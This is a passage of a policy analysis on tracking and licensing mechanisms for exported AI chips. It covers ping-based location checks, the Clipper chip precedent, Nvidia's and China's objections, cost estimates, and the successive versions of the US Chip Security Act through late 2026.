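Location checks reveal little individually but more over a year, because the quickest reply sets the tightest limit on the chip's distance from a landmark. Suppose a chip usually answers a landmark in 8 to 12 milliseconds but once answers in 5. At the speed of light in fiber, that round trip means the chip is within 500 km of the landmark. If a second landmark, 900 km from the first, also gets one reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km of both, in a strip about 100 km wide and 440 km long. That strip may contain only a few large data centers.

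Fist, Burga and Chilukuri say in CNAS's December 2024 paper that pings reveal no precise location and nothing about how a chip is being used. That is true of a single ping, but whoever runs the checks also needs a register of owners and sites, which daily pings would keep up to date. The operator could see how many chips each company had, when it added more and when it switched some off. Joseph Hoefer warned in Tech Policy Press that tracking could broadcast sensitive locations. A stolen register would expose those locations, though a coarse ping would not.

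Licenses also reveal a little about how heavily a chip is used. Rohlf expects licensed chips to report their usage to whoever granted the license. Even without a report, the authority can estimate usage from the dates of renewal requests. If a license covers 30 days of work at full load and the owner requests the next one after 75 days, the chip ran at about 40 percent of full load on average. An owner could hide this by keeping licenses in reserve, if the authority allowed it.

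Detailed readings reveal much more. One purpose of metering in the December paper is "workload classification", or working out from the readings what kind of job a chip is doing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects some similar data, including memory and configuration details, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. A few months of such readings from a whole cluster could show when an AI company started a large training run, how many chips it used and how often they failed. Customers know about the collection, but the results would be very valuable to a competitor.

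### The Clipper chip

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri give their own example of a mechanism to avoid. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let government agents unlock them with a court order. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed its cipher and kept it secret. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how the system worked:

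1. Two phones agreed on a session key, a secret number that encrypted one call.
2. Each chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its own permanent "unit key". It sent this copy in a 128-bit field, along with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors.
3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.
4. An agent who intercepted the call unlocked the field with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number.
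5. Two escrow agencies each held one share of that chip's unit key, and neither share was any use alone. The agent combined the shares, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

Blaze was then a researcher at AT&T, the only company that ever made a full product with Clipper. The NSA supplied a card containing a related chip for experiments and agreed that Blaze could publish the results. Blaze found that the receiving chip could check a field only by its checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, with 65,536 possible values, so a user could try made-up fields until the chip accepted one, typically after tens of thousands of attempts. The call would then have the government's strong encryption, but the field would contain nothing that agents could use.

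This flaw let users keep the benefit of the chip while escaping the rule attached to it. A license check on a smuggled GPU might fail in the same way. The risk of strangers listening to calls came instead from the agencies' database of unit keys, and critics asked from the start how the government would protect it. No CNAS mechanism involves a spare key to the owner's data, so the comparison with Clipper is weak on privacy. It is stronger on control, because both kinds of chip contain secrets that their owners aren't meant to access.

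Clipper also came with an incentive much like one in the CNAS proposal. Companies that used it could export strong encryption without the special license they otherwise needed.

The policy lasted until 1997, three years after Blaze discovered the technical flaw, so the flaw doesn't seem to have ended it. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry and campaign groups. They concluded that the policy most likely failed because American technology companies argued that it would shut them out of foreign markets. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when the government announced Clipper, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at this argument.

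Fear of losing foreign sales can end a policy like this, but Clipper is poor evidence that the sales would have been lost. CSIS writes that US technology companies suffered commercial losses over Clipper, but the losses that Jarvis and Martin document, citing a 1998 advisory report, came from limits on exporting strong encryption. Those limits sent business to German, Swiss, Israeli and other suppliers.

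### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on August 5, 2025, Nvidia argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a single point of failure and a permanent flaw outside the user's control, which hackers and hostile states would exploit. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies hurried to fix them. Nvidia thinks it would be reckless to add weaknesses on purpose. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping remote control of the parking brake on a car it has sold.

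Much of this doesn't apply to location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that timing a signed reply needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. But the chip must answer outside messages, and CSIS reports that critics worry "calling home" gives attackers an opening. Some data centers have no outside connection for security reasons, so pings can't reach them.

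The argument is stronger against operating licenses. A thief who stole the authority's signing key could issue free licenses but couldn't stop anyone's chips. To do that, an attacker would block renewals by keeping the authority's servers offline until the current licenses ran out. With 90-day licenses, this would probably fail because the authority would have weeks to recover. With daily licenses and no reserves, the same attack could stop every licensed chip within a day, making the authority the kind of single point of failure that Nvidia describes.

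One reply to Nvidia is that its customers already trust it with comparable power. An H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia could write and sign a version that refused to compute, and a government might be able to order it to. But the owner would have to install that version. A suspicious owner can keep the old firmware, and Nvidia can't reach a chip with no network connection. An expiring license would remove that choice by forcing updates. Buyers already depend on Nvidia's good faith, but licensing would give Nvidia a power it doesn't have now.

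Nvidia distinguishes acceptable software features by whether the user consents to them. Its August 2025 statement defended "optional software features, controlled by the user". Fifteen months later, it announced that Fleet Intelligence, previously optional, would be mandatory for newer cloud companies outside the United States. The software still can't switch off a GPU.

Rohlf compares on-chip governance to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying a film or running a program without the seller's permission. Both depend on hiding a secret in a device from its owner. DRM is harder to enforce in one way, because a single cracked copy of a film can be shared worldwide, while chips have to be cracked one at a time unless they share a flaw. The comparison is less favorable to on-chip governance on ownership, because a company that paid $50,000 for a chip with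 a license check couldn't inspect or replace the part that controls whether the chip runs. Better tamper protection would make chips harder for attackers to crack, but it would also further reduce the owner's control.

### China's response to the H20

The US government lifted its restriction on Nvidia's H20 in July 2025. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It also said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door that would let somebody control them remotely.

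The regulator's concern about tracking had some basis, since Transformer describes a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s. There is no public evidence of a remote shutdown feature, but American researchers had spent 18 months publishing designs for features like these before Chinese officials raised the issue.

State media took up the complaint. *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to GCN's *China media questions safety of Nvidia H20 chips*. On August 10, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called the H20 neither advanced nor safe and said that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). Nvidia could hardly have met the demand for proof, because a company can't easily show that a closed chip with tens of billions of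 transistors has nothing hidden in it.

### Whether buyers have gone elsewhere

Nobody has shown that customers in any country have bought fewer American AI chips because of fears about tracking or shutdown. In China, such an effect would be hard to separate from the government's older drive for domestic chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the US controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" that drive. Those controls came more than a year before CNAS published its first design and almost three years before the H20 summons.

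China's drive for self-reliance also shaped its debate over the H200. The US agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes a Chinese debate about whether to buy H200s to speed up AI development or reject them to build up domestic supply. Few H200s seem to have arrived since, but self-reliance explains that at least as well as security concerns do. A government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips has a reason to call American ones unsafe even if it doesn't believe they are.

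Customers in China have bought large numbers of smuggled American chips, so the possibility of a hidden switch evidently didn't deter them. They might still pay less for a chip with a license check, since the check is meant to make smuggled chips worth less to them.

CSIS predicts, without citing purchase data, that some lawful buyers, both governments and companies, in Asia, the Middle East and Europe will look for alternatives, which would benefit suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. It draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from buying the plane or reconsidered, partly because of worries about US control through its software. CSIS also lists rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy among their reasons, so it is unclear from this case how much the software mattered.

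AI companies also have few good substitutes. Transformer reports that Huawei, the obvious Chinese alternative, is still far behind in quality and scale. Buyers who dislike the mechanisms may therefore put up with them for now and leave when a rival catches up. In that case, sales figures from the next year or two would not show the later loss of customers.

Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement could provide better evidence of whether tracking drives foreign buyers away. It applies to newer cloud companies outside the United States but not to similar companies inside it. If the foreign companies move to other suppliers faster than the American ones, tracking would be a plausible cause.

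### Safeguards

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes mechanisms that are "fully open source and auditable", so that every party to an agreement could trust them. OpenTitan and Caliptra show that engineers can design a security module in public, although neither design enforces export rules. An open design can still be unsafe. Jarvis and Martin describe a random number generator in a published international standard. Researchers found a weakness in it in 2007, and in 2013 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had put the weakness there. Publication let outsiders find the flaw, but several products included the generator anyway.

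Blaze's work on Clipper is an encouraging sign for outside audits, since one researcher with a sample card and permission to publish found a serious flaw within about a year of the announcement. Checking that a factory made the chip to the published design is much harder. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to detect tampering between design and manufacture. They found that no single method gives enough protection and recommended combining several. Withers also co-wrote CNAS's January 2024 report.

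*Shared signing authority.* No chipmaker has a licensing system in which several parties must sign, so the closest precedent is again Clipper, which split its keys between two escrow agencies. Both agencies belonged to the federal government, so the split did little to reassure people who distrusted that government. In 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let private companies hold the keys. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop the idea, but the policy collapsed the next year. A signer would reassure a buyer in Malaysia only if the US government couldn't control it, and the US has little reason to give such a signer a veto over its export controls.

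The version of the Chip Security Act that CSIS analyzed would prohibit any feature that disables a chip without due process, and would require the Secretary of Commerce to make sure that the mechanisms don't create exploitable weaknesses. The bill is not law, so no court has tested these limits. Even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal them, and a foreign company might struggle to enforce them from abroad. Clipper's court-order requirement was also a legal limit, and many people doubted that the government would respect it.

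## Industry cost, export incentives and legislation

Chipmakers have little reason to add a feature that their customers may dislike and that mainly helps a government enforce its rules. The CNAS report proposed giving chipmakers easier access to export markets in return for adding such features. The US government has done little to make that offer, while Congress has come close to requiring security measures for exported AI chips.

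### What the CNAS authors asked for

In a January 2024 CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed an executive order to create a working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its members would come from the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies, and a panel of engineers from companies and universities would advise it. The White House had issued no such order by December 2024, when the second paper came out. Industry groups have also wanted NIST to lead, but they want it to study whether the techniques work before Congress requires any of them.

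According to the January report, chip companies would likely do most of the development. Outside laboratories could develop parts the whole industry would share, such as tamper-proof enclosures. NIST would help find public money for this work, partly through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would also publish reference implementations, working examples for chipmakers to build on.

The State and Commerce Departments would meanwhile talk to Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, the countries that matter most in the supply chain. Otherwise, a buyer who disliked the mechanisms might eventually get chips from a country that didn't require them. The report also suggests working with the United Kingdom and the European Union on agreements to report computing use.

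The report proposes "advance export market commitments" to pay for the companies' share of the work. The idea comes from vaccines, where governments have promised to buy a product if somebody develops it. The Commerce Department would promise a chip company access to foreign markets if its chips had certain security features. For example, it might agree not to extend export controls to new countries, or to control particular users instead of whole countries.

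The comparison with vaccines is loose, because a vaccine maker gets a guaranteed buyer, while a chipmaker would get only permission to look for one. Granting permission does have the advantage of costing no public money.

By December 2024 the list of requests had shrunk to three. In its announcement of the paper, CNAS (2024) lists them as research funding, conditional export licensing and better security standards for AI hardware.

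### A chipmaker's decision

A chipmaker deciding whether to add a feature might compare the two sides of

*q* × *G* > *E* + *c* × *N*

Here *G* is the extra profit from the promised market, *q* is the chance that the government keeps its promise, *E* is the cost of developing the feature, *c* is the added cost per chip, and *N* is the number of chips with the feature.

Suppose the promise would bring in $1.5 billion of extra sales, half of it profit, so *G* is $750 million. A hardened security module might take 200 engineers two and a half years. At $400,000 per engineer per year, *E* is $200 million. If the module adds $50 to the cost of each chip and the company puts it on 2 million chips, because a separate export version would be awkward to make, the total rises to $300 million. The company should then go ahead only if it thinks the government is more than 40 percent likely to keep the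 promise.

A software-only location check is a much easier decision. Brass and Aarne put the cost at under $1 million for several years. Even at ten times that cost, a chance of about 1.3 percent would be enough to justify it.

The inputs for the module are invented, but the two cases do differ. Market access could easily persuade a company to support pings. The revenue from it might not cover the cost of a security module, which takes 18 months to four years to develop, because US export policy rarely stays the same for that long. For example, the government restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction three months later. A company that began work on a module in January 2024 would have had to guess what a different administration would allow in 2026 or 2027.

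The reward also depends on the company having chips to spare. If customers elsewhere would buy everything it can make, opening another market would add little profit, and *G* could be close to zero. In that case, the threat of losing a market wouldn't work well either.

### Burga's version of conditional licensing

Tao Burga, who co-wrote the December 2024 paper, later turned the idea into draft regulations. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* starts from an exception in a rule that BIS issued in January 2025. The exception let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, or chips of equivalent power, without an export license. Burga valued the 1,700 H100s at $25,000 each, or $42.5 million in total. The exception did not limit how many companies in each country could use it, so a smuggler who set up ten shell companies could have received 17,000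 chips a year.

Burga would lower the limit to 200 chips per company in the countries most likely to pass them on, including Malaysia and Singapore. Companies there could still receive 1,700 if the chips had a new "High Security" certificate. The chipmaker would have to show two things to get one:

- BIS and the exporter can easily check, perhaps every month, that the chip has not moved to a forbidden place, or the chip becomes much less useful if it does. A chip could also meet both conditions.
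- Tampering is either hard or leaves evidence, and removing the protection from many chips costs much more than removing it from one.

A chipmaker with certified chips could sell an extra $37.5 million a year to each buyer who wanted the full 1,700. Forty such buyers would make up the $1.5 billion in the earlier example. If AMD had the certificate and Nvidia didn't, AMD could sell these buyers more than eight times as many chips as Nvidia could.

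Burga's plan tightens the rules for ordinary chips instead of relaxing them for secure ones. If someone broke the security features, smugglers could get no more chips than they can under the existing rule. The plan is therefore safer for the government than the January 2024 proposal, but less attractive to the industry, which would be working to keep its existing sales.

The two proposals also differ on China. The January 2024 report suggested easier licenses for some lower-risk Chinese customers. Burga rules this out for both China and Russia, because a determined state might get around any of the mechanisms. Burga's position is more cautious and fits the evidence that no current chip can withstand an attack by a state laboratory.

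BIS lacks the staff and money to test every design, so Burga proposes requiring chipmakers to prove that their features work. The Defense Department and NIST would help BIS. BIS could withdraw a certificate if the protection later failed, but that wouldn't recover the certified chips already abroad, which might number in the thousands.

Burga's main precedent is a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the owner encrypted it well enough. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, which shows that BIS can write a condition that companies will build products to satisfy. However, cloud customers wanted encryption anyway, while few customers want a chip that reports its location or needs permission to run.

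### What came of the 2023 request

BIS raised the idea of conditional controls in its October 2023 request for hardware that could limit AI training, before CNAS published either design. Aarne, Fist and Withers took this as a sign of official interest and advised chip companies to start work on security features early, in case these became a condition of export.

BIS never created an exemption for chips with such limits. According to Burga, it came closest with a January 2025 rule. The rule offered data center companies in some countries a status that let them import large numbers of chips if they could verify that the chips stayed in the country. It listed delay-based location checks as one possible way to do this.

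That was a month after the December CNAS paper, which had put such checks first. But a rule of that size takes much longer than a month to write, so the timing isn't evidence that CNAS influenced it. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it, so neither the location condition nor the limit that Burga wanted to change had much chance to work.

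### What the features would cost

Nobody has published a total cost for the CNAS design. The industry objects to several kinds of cost, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

Brass and Aarne estimate the engineering cost of software-only location checks at $1 million. A prototype guarantee processor would cost up to $5,000 per unit. The only estimate for the security module, which would do the most, is the CNAS estimate of engineering time. The $200 million above is a guess at what that time might cost.

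A feature that needs new circuits has to be ready before a chipmaker finishes a design, and waiting for it could delay a whole product. There is no public figure for such a delay. Chipmakers can add a firmware feature later, which is one reason engineers resist location checks less than the rest of the proposed governance design.

Answering a ping takes one signature, which is trivial for a chip that does about 10^15 operations per second. Petrie's embedded off-switches would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. No one has measured how much a guarantee processor would slow down training.

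*Support.* This cost may be larger than it looks, because chips break. Meta's failure rate was about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. A million exported chips running all month would have

1,000,000 × 720 / 50,000 = 14,400 failures.

Most interruptions would be brief. But if one in ten prevented a chip from responding to its checks, someone would still have to explain 1,440 unresponsive chips every month, and nearly all of these cases would involve no wrongdoing.

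The added code also needs maintenance for as long as the chips are in use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American and allied governments use the same chips that companies export. An attacker who found a flaw in the location feature might learn where those governments keep their chips.

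Exporters currently face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so knowing less can be safer for them. A chipmaker that receives daily location reports can't easily claim ignorance. Under export control law, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $240 million for an order like the Malaysian one. For the government, the resulting pressure on chipmakers to investigate is one of the benefits.

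There are no purchase data for estimating lost sales, and it is equally hard to find data on the sales that better security might bring in.

### The industry's public and private positions

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in a statement on March 3, 2026 (SIA, 2026). Its president, John Neuffer, said the group could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also called the features "complex, costly, and unproven", and warned that rushing to require them could damage trust in American chips.

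Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account, published on November 12. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), people from Nvidia who were working with Foster on technical questions agreed that the company could meet the bill's requirements. Foster did not ask them why Nvidia wasn't already doing so voluntarily.

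Foster is the only source for this account and has a bill to promote. But Foster is also a physicist who has designed computer chips, as Reuters noted in 2025, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood a technical conversation.

Foster's account and the SIA statement don't necessarily conflict, because Nvidia might be able to time a signed reply even if the industry can't build a security module that would withstand attack by a state. "Untested" is a fair description of most of the CNAS mechanisms, but it is harder to defend for location checks now that Nvidia itself offers a tool for verifying where its chips are.

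NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies backing the bill told congressional leaders that better verification would "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. CNAS makes the same argument about incentives. A company that sells location technology would also gain customers if the law required it, so its forecast of higher sales deserves as much suspicion as the SIA's forecast of lost trust. Neither the bill nor any current rule guarantees faster approvals.

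### The Chip Security Act

Foster's original plan was close to the CNAS operating license. In early May 2025, he told Reuters about a bill under which regulators would require tracking and stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The bill that eight House members introduced on May 15 required only location checks at first, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led it with Foster. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists a Senate companion bill from Tom Cotton of Arkansas.

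The *Chip Security Act* bill (Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every controlled chip before export. Commerce would also have to finish a study of stronger mechanisms within a year of the bill becoming law, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them within two more years. Metering and operating licenses could both have become legal requirements this way.

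The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast says the country needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

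The 2025 bill would have required chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms, while the committee's version would require them to be "secured by" one. The change matters because the new wording allows a chip to be secured without adding anything to it, for example by an inspector visiting the data center. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition of a mechanism, which includes "periodic on-site audits". Commerce would decide which mechanism to require.

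Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that periodic audits might be predictable or announced in advance, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Malaysian case supports this objection, because the smugglers knew their order would trigger a visit and had the chips in place for it.

On June 28, Huizenga filed the bill again as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, names three kinds of mechanism and lets Commerce accept others:

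- audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable organization that all the chips are accounted for, if the organization keeps secure control of them
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with its own data center in Malaysia might only have to sign a statement, while an unknown local company might have to answer pings.

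The June text gives Commerce more freedom than the March text. The March text applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text applies it only as far as it is consistent with the recommendations that Commerce itself will send to Congress. The March text also required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a check fails, whereas under the June text the rule "may" include one.

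| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on the chip | Any mechanism Commerce accepts, including audits |
| Deadline for it | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring those mechanisms | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may |
| Workload checks and limits on illegally acquired chips | Commerce must study them | Not mentioned in the study |
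| Waiver | None | Allowed under strict conditions |

To use the waiver, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

### How the bill compares with the CNAS designs

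The June text names only one of the CNAS mechanisms, location checks, and makes them optional. It expressly does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that restricts a chip based on its location) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Commerce therefore does not have to pursue a hardened security module.

Under this clause, the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one either. Supporters describe the clause as stronger than that. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware, and CSIS read an earlier draft in a similar way. The June text also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so it does not give foreign buyers a firm guarantee.

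The bill is very different from the CNAS proposal, in which companies would earn easier exports by adding features. In the June text, the requirement comes first, and Commerce only has to tell Congress whether it recommends more flexible export rules for chips with the mechanisms. Commerce has no obligation to make such a recommendation or to act on one.

Burga had warned that requiring features on every exported chip could backfire by forcing companies to use mechanisms that weren't ready, but made an exception for well-understood ones that current chips support, such as delay-based location checks. The bill's first stage fits that exception. However, this stage leaves out the safety purpose almost entirely, because it places no requirements on chips inside the United States, where many of the largest training runs take place.

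Two provisions could still help the broader effort at on-chip governance. The first allows Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which location checks need. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. The second requires Commerce to estimate what it would cost to defeat each mechanism "at-scale", and that cost determines whether tamper protection would stop smugglers.

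The bill doesn't cite CNAS. Its term "landmark server" matches the language of Brass and Aarne's paper for IAPS, and Reuters quoted Tim Fist when it reported on Foster's plan, so the people drafting the bill could easily have known this research. But the public record doesn't show that CNAS's proposals caused the bill or shaped particular provisions.

### The remote-access rule

On November 15, 2026, while Congress was negotiating, BIS announced a rule on rented chips that does not use any on-chip mechanism. The rule took effect four days later. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export rule.

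AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the rule treats remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster describes it more precisely as a control on how a data center uses its chips. The data center needs a license if it supplies "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers already supplying such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access.

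A chip cannot identify a data center's customers or their owners, so even the full CNAS design would have helped only with enforcement, for example by disabling chips whose owner had broken the rule.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled in the first few weeks after the rule came out. Some of the delayed business may go ahead once licenses arrive. The count is one of the few dollar figures in this debate, but it measures the cost of a broad rule rather than of on-chip mechanisms.

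It therefore gives some support to the CNAS argument that blunt controls are expensive. If location checks let BIS approve even 1 percent of that business sooner, the benefit would be about $126 million, many times what the checks should cost. But much of the business may involve Chinese customers whom BIS means to exclude, and location checks would not make those contracts acceptable.

### Huang's testimony

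In May 2025, around the time the Chip Security Act appeared, Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that Nvidia's AI chips were being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because it is too complex, and promised to share information with the government (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

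Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The claim about detection is easier to justify than the one about prevention, since the software can't stop a chip from working. The other measures in the statement concern people and procedures. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee to oversee national security and export controls.

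Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and said Nvidia would keep investigating. He also said that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Both statements are about what Nvidia believed, and a company can be sincere about its customers and still be wrong. It therefore matters who checks the chips and what the seller is obliged to find out.

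The written statement takes no position on the Chip Security Act. In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### The December defense bill

Scott also endorsed a group of chip bills that day. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signaled support for them. The bills would become part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

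The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). House and Senate leaders then had to agree on a final text. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed to add three export-control bills. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

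The Chip Security Act is probably another of the three, since MIT Technology Review listed it in November among three chip-security bills under consideration for the defense bill. As of December 5 it was not law, and negotiators were still expected to release the final text, which could differ from the June amendment.

If the June deadlines are kept and the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce would report to Congress by late July 2027 and propose regulations by late September. Exported chips would need some kind of security mechanism by the end of 2027. Any stronger mechanisms could come as late as the end of 2030, nearly seven years after the first CNAS report.

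Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate, and to have that license checked before they could connect. This would revive the part of the 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out.
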